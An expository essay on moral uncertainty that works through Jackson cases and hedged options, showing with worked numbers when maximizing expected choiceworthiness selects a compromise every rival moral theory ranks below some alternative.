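# Hedged options that every rival moral theory judges wrong

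## The three-drug case and its moral version

Moral uncertainty is doubt about right and wrong that remains even when a person knows all the relevant facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether she may eat out or has to donate.

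Philosophers disagree about how someone in Alice's position should choose. One prominent proposal is that she should handle moral doubt as she would handle doubt about a medical diagnosis. She considers how good each option would be under each moral theory she finds credible, and gives more weight to the likelier theories. This procedure sometimes selects a *hedged option*, a compromise that every one of those theories ranks below some alternative, though not always the same one. If any option short of the best is wrong, the procedure can lead her to do something she is sure is wrong.

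The question of how to act on moral doubt is several centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a seventeenth-century dispute among Catholic theologians. Jansenists held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an action if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, partly in writing on abortion, and have given it sustained attention since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* appeared in 2000. The puzzle about hedged options, however, takes its form from a case about prescribing drugs in which the doctor has no moral doubts.

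### One safe drug and two gambles

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published the three-drug case in 1991. In it, Jill is a physician whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A is very likely to relieve the complaint but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

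Most people who consider the case think that Jill should prescribe drug A. The Stanford entry shows why with some numbers. It assigns each outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher the more reason there is to bring the outcome about: 100 for a complete cure, 90 for a partial cure and -100 for John's death. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, and drug A is sure to give partial relief, the figures are these:

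| Option | B is the cure (50%) | C is the cure (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | -100 | 0 |
| Drug C | -100 | 100 | 0 |

Drug A has by far the highest expected utility. On these numbers, Jill would have to be more than 95 per cent confident that drug B was the cure before its expected utility exceeded drug A's, because a complete cure is worth only 10 points more than a partial one, while a mistake loses 190.

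Yet drug A is also the one option Jill knows is not the best. If she knew all the facts, she would prescribe B or C, whichever was the cure. Philosophers describe this difference by distinguishing two senses of "ought". The *objective ought* concerns what a person should do given all the facts, including the facts about morality, while the *subjective ought* concerns what she should do given what she believes. Jill objectively ought to prescribe the drug that will cure John, but she subjectively ought to prescribe drug A.

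There is also an *evidence-relative ought*, which concerns what a person should do given her evidence. It usually agrees with the subjective ought, but the two differ if Jill has misread the medical literature and believes things it does not support. Philosophers dispute whether these are distinct senses of "ought" or rival accounts of a single sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two reasons to have an ought besides the objective one. First, we would blame Jill for prescribing drug B even if she got lucky and cured John, but not for prescribing drug A. Second, it seems that morality should give people guidance they can use, and "prescribe whichever drug is the cure" is useless advice to someone who cannot identify the cure.

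Jackson's case shows that a person who does not know which option is objectively right subjectively ought, in some cases, to choose one that is not the most likely to be. Drugs B and C each have a 50 per cent chance of being objectively right and drug A has none, yet Jill subjectively ought to prescribe A. The case is also a problem for a weaker principle, that a person subjectively ought to do whatever she is sure she objectively ought to do. Jill is sure that she objectively ought to avoid prescribing drug A, but she can avoid it only by prescribing B or C, and either would have a 50 per cent chance of killing John.

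Philosophers now call choices of this kind *Jackson cases*, although Jackson was not the first to describe one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Donald Regan gave a case with the same structure in 1980, as did Derek Parfit. *What We Together Do*, a rough draft by Parfit from 1988, contains an early version of his case. In it, rising floodwater has trapped several miners, and the rescuers must close one of three floodgates before they can find out which of two shafts the men are in. Closing Gate 1 saves ten lives if the men are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing Gate 2 does the reverse. Closing Gate 3 saves nine wherever they are.

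If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, closing Gate 1 or Gate 2 saves five lives on average, while closing Gate 3 saves nine. Parfit concluded that the rescuers ought to close Gate 3 and that doing so is certain to be objectively wrong, since with full knowledge they could have saved one more man. He called closing Gate 3 "subjectively right", meaning right given what the rescuers have reason to believe, so his verdict concerns the evidence-relative ought. The better-known version comes from Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), where the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. The safe course is to block neither, in which case one of the ten miners drowns.

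### Doubt about morality in place of doubt about drugs

Jill and the rescuers lack a fact about the world that would remove the difficulty. In the moral version of the case, the agent knows all such facts but is unsure about morality.

A *moral theory* ranks a person's options by their *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Utilitarianism and Kantianism are examples, but in this literature a "theory" can also be a view on a single issue, such as whether killing is morally equivalent to letting die. A person's *credence* in a theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. An option's *shortfall* on a theory is how much less choiceworthy it is than the best available option.

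The standard moral version comes from *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018). Susan is a doctor with two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Both have the same condition, and Susan has one vial of a drug that can help. A patient who gets none of it dies. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a disability, at half her healthy level of welfare. If Charlotte gets the whole vial, she recovers completely. If Susan splits the vial, both survive at slightly less than half their healthy levels of welfare.

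Susan knows all of this. She is also certain that the welfare of different individuals should be added up, but she is unsure whether Charlotte's welfare counts. She has a credence of 0.5 in the view that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value (T1) and 0.5 in the view that it has the same moral value as human welfare (T2). She has to act now and cannot learn anything more.

MacAskill and Ord give the welfare that each patient would have under each option. The choiceworthiness figures in the table come from adding up that welfare as T1 and T2 each require. X is the best option under T1, Y is the best under T2, and H is the hedged option.

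| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Choiceworthiness on T1 | Choiceworthiness on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: all to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| H: split the vial | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| Y: all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the vial is not the best option in either of the last two columns. If T1 is true, Susan gives up one point of Anne's welfare to save an animal whose welfare does not matter. If T2 is true, she produces a total of 98 when she could have produced 100. MacAskill and Ord assume at this stage that an option is wrong if any alternative is more choiceworthy. On that assumption, H is wrong by 1 point on T1 and by 2 points on T2, and they call it "slightly wrong" on both.

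X and Y are each permissible on one theory and, in MacAskill and Ord's words, "extremely wrong" on the other, with a shortfall of 50. If T2 is true, Susan objectively ought to give the whole vial to Charlotte. But she cannot know this, and if she acts on T2 she runs a 50 per cent risk of letting a human being die for the sake of something worthless. MacAskill and Ord conclude that she would be morally reckless not to split the vial, much as a doctor in Jill's position would be reckless to pass over the safe drug.

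The rule they defend turns this judgement into a calculation. *Maximizing expected choiceworthiness* (MEC) means choosing the option whose choiceworthiness, averaged over the theories by credence, is highest. For any option O, and theories T1, T2 and so on, the quantity to maximize is

EC(O) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(O)

where C(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in theory Tᵢ, CWᵢ(O) is the choiceworthiness of O on that theory, and the sum runs over all the theories in which she has some credence. The formula is the one for expected utility, with moral theories in place of the possible facts about the drugs. For Susan it gives:

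- EC(X) = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50
- EC(H) = 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5
- EC(Y) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50

So MEC selects H, and not by a small margin.

Unlike the drug case, this calculation adds a number from T1 to a number from T2, so it needs the two theories to measure choiceworthiness in the same unit. An *intertheoretic comparison* is a claim that a moral difference on one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a moral difference on another, and MacAskill and Ord apply MEC only where such comparisons are possible. The comparison looks easy in the Susan case because T1 and T2 agree about the value of human welfare and disagree only about whether to add anything for the chimpanzee, so a unit of Anne's welfare can serve as the common measure. It is much less clear what could serve as a common measure between, say, utilitarianism and a Kantian theory.

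### What makes something a Jackson case

The drug case and the Susan case plainly resemble each other, but it helps to have a test for when a choice is of this type. Claire Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, gives three criteria:

1. The agent morally ought to choose an option that is suboptimal.
2. The agent knows that this option is suboptimal.
3. Choosing any other option would be unacceptably reckless.

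Jill's choice meets all three conditions. Susan's clearly meets the second, since she can work out that H falls short on both theories. Whether it meets the first and third depends on whether moral doubt affects what a person ought to do as doubt about drugs does. Field argues that it does, against philosophers who hold that only factual doubt matters here. She uses her own cases of a torn voter and a doctor whose patient wants a healthy leg amputated.

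Field's criteria do not mention expected value, so a case can meet them even if MEC does not favor the safe option. In her general model of a Jackson case, each of the two risky options is worth either +100 or -100, and the safe option is worth 0. If the agent thinks the good and bad results equally likely, all three options have an expected value of 0. Someone who thinks the safe option is clearly the right one in that model must be counting risk itself as a reason against the other two. In Jill's and Susan's choices, the safe option falls only slightly short of the best possible result, so MEC selects it despite being neutral about risk.

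Jill and Susan differ in a way that no choice of numbers removes. Jill can be fully confident of a single moral theory and find support for drug A within it. Parfit's draft shows how this works for act consequentialism, the theory that the objectively right act is the one with the best outcome. The theory also has a standard for people who lack information, which is to do whatever has the greatest expected goodness, and by that standard the safe option is right. Susan cannot appeal to a second standard, because she knows everything about the vial and the patients, and Parfit notes that the two kinds of rightness coincide when a person knows all the relevant facts. T1 ranks X first, T2 ranks Y first, and she has nothing to be uncertain about under either theory, so no theory she believes might be true supports splitting the vial, even as a precaution.

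The case for splitting comes entirely from MEC, a rule that belongs to neither theory. MacAskill and Ord accept that Susan, considering the hedged option, "is certain that it's wrong", but they still hold that she should choose it.

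## When the calculation picks an option that every theory rejects

MEC takes no account of whether an option comes first on any theory. It depends only on how far each option falls short on each theory and how likely that theory is to be true. An option that falls slightly short everywhere can therefore beat options that are perfect on one theory and terrible on another. Rearranging the formula makes this plain. (The derivations and calculations that follow are the author's own, except where the text credits a source.)

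Let Mᵢ be the choiceworthiness of the best available option on theory Tᵢ, and let Sᵢ(O) be the shortfall of option O on that theory, so that Sᵢ(O) = Mᵢ − CWᵢ(O). Expected choiceworthiness then becomes

EC(O) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × Mᵢ − Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × Sᵢ(O)

The first sum does not contain O, so it is the same for every option. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness is therefore the same as minimizing the second sum, the expected shortfall.

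For Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, the first sum is 75 and the shortfalls are these:

| Option | Shortfall on T1 | Shortfall on T2 | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: all to Anne | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| H: split the vial | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Y: all to Charlotte | 50 | 0 | 25 |

An option has an expected shortfall of zero only if it is best on every theory to which Susan gives any credence. Her theories disagree about which option is best, so each of her options falls short on at least one of them. An option gets no special credit in the calculation for falling short on only one.

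### Why there must be at least three options

This problem can arise only when there are at least three options. If there are only two and every theory ranks something above H, they all rank the same alternative above it. H then has the larger shortfall on every theory, so it cannot have the smallest expected shortfall.

For H to win, it needs at least two rivals, and no single rival can be better on every theory. Two claims about H are easy to confuse here:

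- Each theory ranks some alternative above H.
- There is some alternative that each theory ranks above H.

Every theory can rank some other option above H even if no single option ranks above H on every theory, just as every guest at a dinner can prefer another dish to the soup without all preferring the same one. An option is *dominated* if a single alternative is better on every theory. Splitting the vial is not dominated, because giving everything to Anne is better on T1 but much worse on T2, and the reverse is true of giving everything to Charlotte.

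MEC never selects a dominated option. If an alternative scores higher on every theory, its average score is higher too, whatever the credences. MacAskill and Ord's principle of Dominance is slightly stronger because it also covers ties. Under this principle, A is more appropriate than B if A is more choiceworthy on some of the theories a person finds credible and equally choiceworthy on the rest. In their example, a diner would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, in which case the two dishes are equally choiceworthy, but she has some credence in a view on which the risotto is better. Even a small credence in that view breaks the tie, so MEC, like Dominance, ranks the risotto higher.

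In choosing the option MEC selects, Susan has not passed over one that is better according to all her theories, because any change that improves matters on one theory makes them worse on the other. If she had, the complaint that MEC selects something every theory rejects would be devastating.

### When the hedged option can win

Not every undominated compromise can win under MEC. With two theories and three options there is a simple test. Let p be the person's credence in T1, so that her credence in T2 is 1 − p. X has no shortfall on T1 and Y has none on T2, so the expected shortfalls are

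- X: (1 − p) × S₂(X)
- H: p × S₁(H) + (1 − p) × S₂(H)
- Y: p × S₁(Y)

H beats X if the odds on T1, p/(1 − p), are below [S₂(X) − S₂(H)] / S₁(H). When T1 is very likely, it makes more sense just to follow T1. H beats Y if the same odds are above S₂(H) / [S₁(Y) − S₁(H)]. Some credence meets both requirements only if the lower limit is below the upper one. Cross-multiplying and cancelling turns that into

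S₁(H) / S₁(Y) + S₂(H) / S₂(X) < 1

The first fraction is H's shortfall on T1 divided by that of Y, the option T2 ranks first. The second is H's shortfall on T2 divided by that of X, the option T1 ranks first. H wins over some range of credences if the two fractions add up to less than 1, and never wins outright otherwise.

For the safe drug in Jill's case, both shares are 10/200, or 0.05, and they add up to 0.1. The test again gives a threshold of 95 per cent for drug B, and drug C wins below 5 per cent. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* has an example with the same pattern for two moral theories, using values a tenth as large. With credences of 0.51 and 0.49, the compromise scores 9, against 0.2 for X and -0.2 for Y.

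*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives a less lopsided example. X scores 1 on T1 and 0 on T2, Y scores the reverse, and H scores 0.7 on both. The test gives these results for the three cases, with "B is the cure" replacing T1 in the drug case.

| Case | H's share on T1 | H's share on T2 | Sum | H wins when credence in T1 is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
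| Drugs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5% and 95% |
| Susan | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | about 4% and 98% |
| Greaves and Cotton-Barratt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 30% and 70% |

Suppose that H scored 0.4 on both theories instead of 0.7. Neither X nor Y would dominate it, since X would still be worse than H on T2 and Y would still be worse on T1. But the shares would add up to 1.2, and H could not have the highest expected choiceworthiness at any credence. The option favored by whichever theory the person thought more likely would have an expected choiceworthiness of at least 0.5, compared with 0.4 for H.

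A coin toss between X and Y beats this weaker H, because its expected score is 0.5 on each theory and H's is 0.4. The shares for any lottery between X and Y add up to exactly 1, provided that each theory values a lottery at the average value of its prizes. An option is therefore worse on both theories than some lottery between their favourites if its shares add up to more than 1, but not if they add up to less. With any number of theories and options, H maximizes expected choiceworthiness at some credences if and only if no lottery over the other options beats it on every theory.

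For MEC to pick H, H has to do better by each theory's standards than a gamble between X and Y would, so being a compromise is not enough.

### A closer call

Susan's choice is easy for MEC, because the compromise is only slightly worse than the best option on either theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a case called Mining Safari in which the gap is larger. Rising water threatens ten giraffes in shaft A of a mine and twenty canaries in shaft B. A rescuer can block one shaft completely, which saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. She can block neither, and some of each will survive. Or she can partly block both, which washes debris into the shafts and kills all the animals.

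The rescuer is unsure about the moral status of animals. On Peter Singer's utilitarianism, all creatures with moral standing have the same status, so saving a canary is as good as saving a giraffe. On Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view, canaries have a lower status than giraffes, and in this example saving one is a quarter as good. Kaczmarek and colleagues set the value of saving a giraffe at 1 on both views. The first two columns below show their values, and the last shows the average for a rescuer with credence 0.5 in each view.

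| Option | Singer's view (T1) | Kagan's view (T2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: block shaft B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| H: block neither | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Y: block shaft A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEC selects blocking shaft B, and the compromise of blocking neither shaft is a close second. On Singer's view, the compromise has a shortfall of 4 and blocking A has a shortfall of 10. On Kagan's view, the compromise has a shortfall of 2 and blocking B has a shortfall of 5. The compromise's shortfall is therefore 0.4 of the larger one on each view. These shares add up to 0.8, which is less than 1, so the compromise can win. It wins only if the rescuer's credence in Singer's view is between 25 per cent and about 43 per cent. Below that range she should block A, and above it she should block B.

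Kaczmarek and colleagues write that if neither shaft is blocked, six giraffes and twelve canaries would survive. That outcome would be worth 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's, but their table lists 16 and 8, and they base their argument on the table. Using 18 and 9 would change the answer, because blocking neither shaft would then have an expected choiceworthiness of 13.5 at even credence, the highest of any option.

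### What changes when a theory's units change

The range from 25 to 43 per cent is entirely below 50 per cent because more is at stake on Singer's view. Choosing between the two shafts makes a difference of 10 points on that view and only 5 on Kagan's, so Singer's view carries more weight if we give the two views equal credence. But this depends on counting a giraffe's life as 1 on both views.

Neither theory requires that decision. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, a theory with an *interval scale* fixes the ratios between differences in choiceworthiness, but not the size of the unit or the position of zero. If CW is a correct set of numbers for the theory, so is kCW + c, for any positive number k and any number c. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise describe the same temperatures with different units and zeros.

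The constant c makes no difference to MEC, because it raises every option by the same amount and so leaves the shortfalls unchanged. The multiplier k matters because it changes the size of every shortfall on that theory relative to shortfalls on the other one.

Ted Lockhart proposed a way to fix k, which *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes as a form of normalization within each decision. It rescales the theories so that the highest and lowest choiceworthiness among the available options are the same on each theory. In Mining Safari, this means doubling Kagan's numbers. Kagan's view then runs from 10 to 20 across the first three options, as Singer's does. Doubling also equalizes the ranges if one includes the disastrous fourth option.

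A third possibility is to hold the value of a canary's life constant across the two views in place of a giraffe's, which multiplies Kagan's numbers by four. At even credence, the three methods select three different options:

| What the two views have in common | Block B | Block neither | Block A | Neither wins when credence in Singer's view is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A giraffe's life is worth 1 | 12.5 | 12 | 10 | 25% and 43% |
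| The range is the same | 15 | 16 | 15 | 40% and 60% |
| A canary's life is worth 1 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 57% and 75% |

The rescuer's credences, each theory's ranking, and the ratios between differences within each theory are the same in every row. Only the exchange rate between the theories changes.

The exchange rate k does not affect the sum of the shares. Each share divides one shortfall by another on the same theory, so k cancels, and the sum is 0.8 in every row. Multiplying T2's numbers by k multiplies both limits on the odds by k, which moves the range of credences at which H wins but never eliminates it. H can therefore win at some credence however the theories are compared, but whether it wins at a person's actual credences depends on that comparison.

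The further the sum is below 1, the less the exchange rate matters in practice. At even credence, Susan could multiply T2's numbers by any factor between 1/48 and 24.5, and splitting the vial would still be best under MEC. The range is much narrower for the rescuer in Mining Safari. At even credence, blocking neither is best only if she multiplies Kagan's numbers by a factor between 4/3 and 3. Someone who doubts that theories have a precise common unit can therefore be fairly confident that MEC supports the hedge in a case like Susan's, if a rough comparison is possible at all, but not in a case like Mining Safari.

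*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* discusses what to do when the exchange rate is indeterminate. One rule, *V-admissibility*, permits an option if it maximizes expected choiceworthiness on at least one acceptable way of fixing the rate. Suppose the rescuer splits her credence evenly and considers any multiplier of Kagan's numbers between 1 and 2 acceptable. V-admissibility then permits her to block B or to block neither, but not to block A. If every positive multiplier is acceptable, all three options become permissible, and in general H is permissible whenever the shares add up to no more than 1. The rule is arguably too lenient, since it sometimes permits a series of choices that is sure to be worse than another series the person could have chosen.

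Normalizing by range gives a definite answer, but the answer can depend on options that nobody would take. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the difficulty with a grant-maker who is unsure whether all sentient creatures have moral status or only humans do. He receives four applications:

| Proposal | All-species utilitarianism (T1) | Humans-only utilitarianism (T2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
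| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | -50 | 0 |

Eradicating the disease is a hedged option, since T1 ranks the leaflets first and T2 ranks the cash transfers first. Without the rat experiments, both theories have a range of 10, and at even credence eradication has an expected score of 12, against 10 for each of the others. The rat experiments are worse than the cash transfers on both theories, so they have no chance of being funded. But including them stretches T1's range from 10 to 70. Making the ranges equal again means dividing T1's numbers by seven, which puts the cash transfers ahead of eradication, with an expected score of about 5.7 against about 5.6.

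Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest repairing this by measuring the spread only over options that no alternative dominates. That would remove the rats from the calculation and restore the earlier result. But the repair does not show that an equal range is the right exchange rate, and that rate can decide whether MEC selects a hedged option.

### Money that can be divided

The options so far have been separate acts. A person giving money to charity can also divide it in any proportion, so compromise seems easier to justify.

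In a case they call Torn Up, Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, Jane, who intends to give away her fortune. On one moral theory she should fund deworming pills for children in distant countries, and on the other she should fund local soup kitchens. Jane is also sure that a suboptimal sacrifice is wrong, so any division of the money is wrong on both theories. They think Jane should divide the money in proportion to her credences, a view they call Proportionality, and they use the case to show that MEC gives a different answer.

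Suppose that she has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much for deworming as for soup kitchens, and 40 per cent credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d per cent to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the choiceworthiness of her donation is

- on the first theory, 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d
- on the second theory, d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d

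Giving d dollars to deworming has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d. This rises with every extra dollar for deworming, so under MEC, Jane should give deworming all the money, which scores 340. Dividing the money 60–40 would score 308.

The test for hedged options shows why no division can do better. If Jane gives 60 per cent to deworming, her shortfall on the first theory is 40 per cent of what it would be if she gave deworming nothing. On the second theory, it is 60 per cent of what it would be if she gave deworming everything. These shares add up to exactly 1, as they do for every other division. Doubling the second theory's numbers would just send all the money to soup kitchens, because the expected value would become 460 − 0.8d. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reach the same conclusion for *linear* returns, where each extra dollar does as much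 good as the last. MEC then selects one extreme or the other, unless the two tie, in which case every division ties with them.

Even so, the money can go to a cause that ranks highest on none of the theories. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a donor divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. The fertility programme scores 10 on total utilitarianism and -10 on anti-natalism, the contraception programme scores the reverse, and the bed nets score 3 on both.

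Dividing the money equally between fertility and contraception achieves nothing on either view, because the effects cancel out. At even credence, bed nets have an expected choiceworthiness of 3, against 0 for each of the other two programmes, so MEC gives all the money to bed nets, a compromise that both theories regard as suboptimal. The shares add up to 0.7, and bed nets remain the best choice as long as her credence in total utilitarianism is between 35 and 65 per cent.

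A division of the money can win if returns diminish, so that the first dollars given to a cause do more good than later ones. Take a simple model in which each theory values only its own cause, and the value of giving that cause a fraction x of the money is √x. Giving a quarter of the money then achieves half as much as giving all of it. For a donor with 60 per cent credence in the first theory, expected choiceworthiness is

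0.6 × √x + 0.4 × √(1 − x)

where x is the fraction that goes to the first cause. At the maximum, moving a dollar from one cause to the other makes no difference to the total, so 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1 − x). Squaring both sides and solving gives x = 9/13, or about 69 per cent.

This division scores about 0.72, while giving the first cause everything scores 0.6. Each theory ranks giving all the money to its own cause highest. The division achieves about 83 per cent of the maximum value by the first theory's measure and about 55 per cent by the second's. Its shortfalls are therefore about 0.17 and 0.45, and their sum of about 0.61 passes the test. In this model, at every credence strictly between 0 and 1, MEC selects a division that both theories reject.

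The result differs from the 60–40 division that Proportionality requires. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that MEC supports a proportional division only by coincidence, for instance when returns diminish at exactly the right rate. Replacing the square root with a logarithm is one way to produce that rate, if the two theories' units are equal. The best fraction for the first cause is then the donor's credence in the first theory.

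MEC can recommend splitting the money even if returns diminish on only one theory. Lloyd gives an example, for a different purpose, in which the value of giving a fraction x to global health is √x on one theory and the value of giving the rest to future generations is 1 − x on the other. With 60 per cent credence in the first theory, MEC gives global health about 56 per cent of the money. Because returns are linear on the second theory, MEC gives global health all of the money once the donor's credence in the first theory reaches two thirds.

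The case for dividing a donation depends partly on its size. Kaczmarek and colleagues think it reasonable to assume linear returns for an individual whose savings are small compared with global spending on a cause. The assumption is less safe for donors giving away billions, since they could use up the best opportunities in a field. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that many people feel strongly inclined to divide their donations even when returns are arguably linear. They suggest that either the returns in such cases are not linear or dividing the money is not actually better.

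## What it takes for a theory to judge the option wrong

Saying that every theory judges a hedged option wrong can mean either that no theory ranks it best or that every theory forbids it. Much of the writing on moral uncertainty treats these as the same. MacAskill and colleagues define any option short of the best as wrong, and relax the definition only when they discuss *supererogation*, which means doing more good than duty requires.

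Under this definition, an option can very easily be wrong on every theory. Suppose two theories each rank a person's hundred options without ties. If they rank different options first, the other 98 are wrong on both. Whether this is a problem depends on what the theories are like.

### Wrong by a hair

The definition fits *maximizing* theories, on which only the best option is permissible. Act utilitarianism is the usual example. On such a theory, choiceworthiness comes in degrees but permissibility does not. Susan's split would still be wrong on T1 if it fell short by a hundredth of a point instead of one, so calling it wrong conveys little about how bad it is.

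Even people who think we should do more good when it requires no extra sacrifice can reject the definition. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Theron Pummer's principle that it is wrong to do something *much* worse than an alternative that requires no greater sacrifice from you. On that principle, the split is not wrong if T1 is true, because 49 is not much worse than 50. Likewise, if Jane in the Torn Up case were not sure that suboptimal sacrifices are wrong, a divided donation might be permissible on both of her theories.

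### Theories that permit less than the best

Suppose we revise Susan's two theories so that each permits any option within five points of the best. The rankings, the credences and MEC's recommendation stay the same. But the split is now permissible on both theories, while giving either patient the whole vial is still forbidden on one of them. The split is now the only option Susan can be sure is permissible, so there is no longer a puzzle about why she should choose it.

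Not every permissive theory helps in this way. A more familiar reason for permitting suboptimal acts is that the best act would require too much sacrifice from the agent. Philosophers call this kind of permission an *agent-centred option*. Susan herself sacrifices nothing whichever patient she treats, so such an option would not permit the split.

Agent-centred options are also a problem for MEC. *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, by Kaczmarek and Lloyd, describes a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless you put your legs in its path, which would destroy your legs. You are confident in a commonsense theory on which the sacrifice is admirable but optional, but you also have some credence in a demanding theory on which refusing would be seriously wrong.

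To apply MEC, you have to decide how the two acts compare in choiceworthiness on the commonsense theory. If the sacrifice is at least as choiceworthy as refusing, it has the higher expected choiceworthiness and you ought to make it. If it is less choiceworthy, because of your interest in keeping your legs, the answer depends on your credence in each theory and how much the acts differ in choiceworthiness on each. Even if you are 99 per cent sure that you are free to choose, MEC requires one particular act unless the two tie in expected choiceworthiness, which is rare.

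MacAskill and colleagues suggest that someone who holds a theory of this kind should count the supererogatory act as more choiceworthy, even though both acts are permissible. They concede that this is awkward, because a person certain of such a theory would know that both acts were morally permissible, yet only one would be rationally permissible. They suggest that she may need a separate theory of what is permissible under moral uncertainty, which they do not try to supply.

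Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and permissibility*, evaluate sets of options instead of single acts, while Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, permit any option that maximizes expected utility relative to some permissible preference. Kaczmarek and Lloyd stay closer to MEC. They give each option two scores. Its *requiring strength* measures how far the reasons for it count towards making it obligatory, and its *justifying strength* measures how far they count towards making it permissible. An option is permissible on a theory if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. Their rule for moral uncertainty, Expected Balance of Reasons (EBR), applies the same test to the options' average scores across theories.

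The commonsense theory here is Daniel Muñoz's view that people have rights against themselves, which they can waive. Your right over your own legs justifies refusing to sacrifice them but does not require you to refuse. The table lists requiring strength first and justifying strength second. Credence is split evenly between Muñoz's view and Peter Singer's more demanding utilitarianism.

| Option | Muñoz's view | Singer's view | Average |
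|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 / 10 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 5.25 |
| Rescue the five | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |

Refusing has an average justifying strength of 5.25, slightly more than the requiring strength of rescue, which is 5, so EBR permits both. With eight people on the track, the requiring strength of rescue rises to 8, and EBR requires the sacrifice.

It might seem that a rule so attentive to permissibility would steer clear of options that every theory forbids. But Kaczmarek and Lloyd give an example in which it does not, again with even credences:

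| Option | T1 | T2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
| E | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 |
| F | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 5 |

T1 requires D and T2 requires F. Both theories forbid E, because its justifying strength of 6 is less than 10. Yet EBR permits all three options, since 6 is greater than the average requiring strength of either alternative. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find this surprising but not especially implausible, and they add that D and F are still, in a sense, morally better than E.

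A rule they reject, which minimizes expected wrongfulness, would select E alone. E falls 4 points short of being permissible on each theory, while D and F each fall 10 points short on one theory, for an average of 5. So making room for permissible suboptimal acts does not solve the problem, because it removes some cases, like the revised version of Susan's, but creates others in which the hedged option is forbidden and not just second best.

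### When a compromise breaks a prohibition

Some theories forbid certain acts even when those acts would have the best consequences. In a trolley case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, two strangers will die unless you push George, a man with a heavy backpack, into the trolley's path. Pushing him would save them but kill him. You have 10 per cent credence in a theory on which you should push him, and 90 per cent in one on which you must not, because he has not waived his right against bodily harm.

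They then add an option that looks like a compromise. You could dangle George's legs over the track. He would survive, and the trolley would kill the first stranger but stop before reaching the second. As they point out, this does not partially respect George's right, because you would be using his body without his consent. The theory that forbids pushing him forbids this too.

Whether MEC could ever recommend dangling George's legs depends on whether violations of his rights come in degrees. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the first theory gives pushing George 100 points, dangling his legs 90 and doing nothing 0. The rights theory gives doing nothing 100 and pushing him 0. If maiming George is a lesser violation than killing him, the rights theory might give dangling his legs 60. At even credence, MEC would then select dangling his legs, with 75 points against 50 for each alternative.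 At the original credences of 10 and 90 per cent, it would select doing nothing, with 90 points against 63 for dangling his legs.

If the right is all-or-nothing, so that any violation is as bad as any other, dangling his legs scores 0 on the rights theory, the same as pushing him. It scores lower than pushing him on the other theory, so MEC never selects this compromise, whatever the credences.

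It is not obvious, however, that deontologists, who believe in strict prohibitions, should use MEC at all. If breaking a prohibition is infinitely bad, any risk of breaking one makes an act's expected value infinitely bad. Deontologists often say instead that an act is acceptable if the chance that it breaks a prohibition is below some threshold. Critics reply that any particular threshold looks arbitrary.

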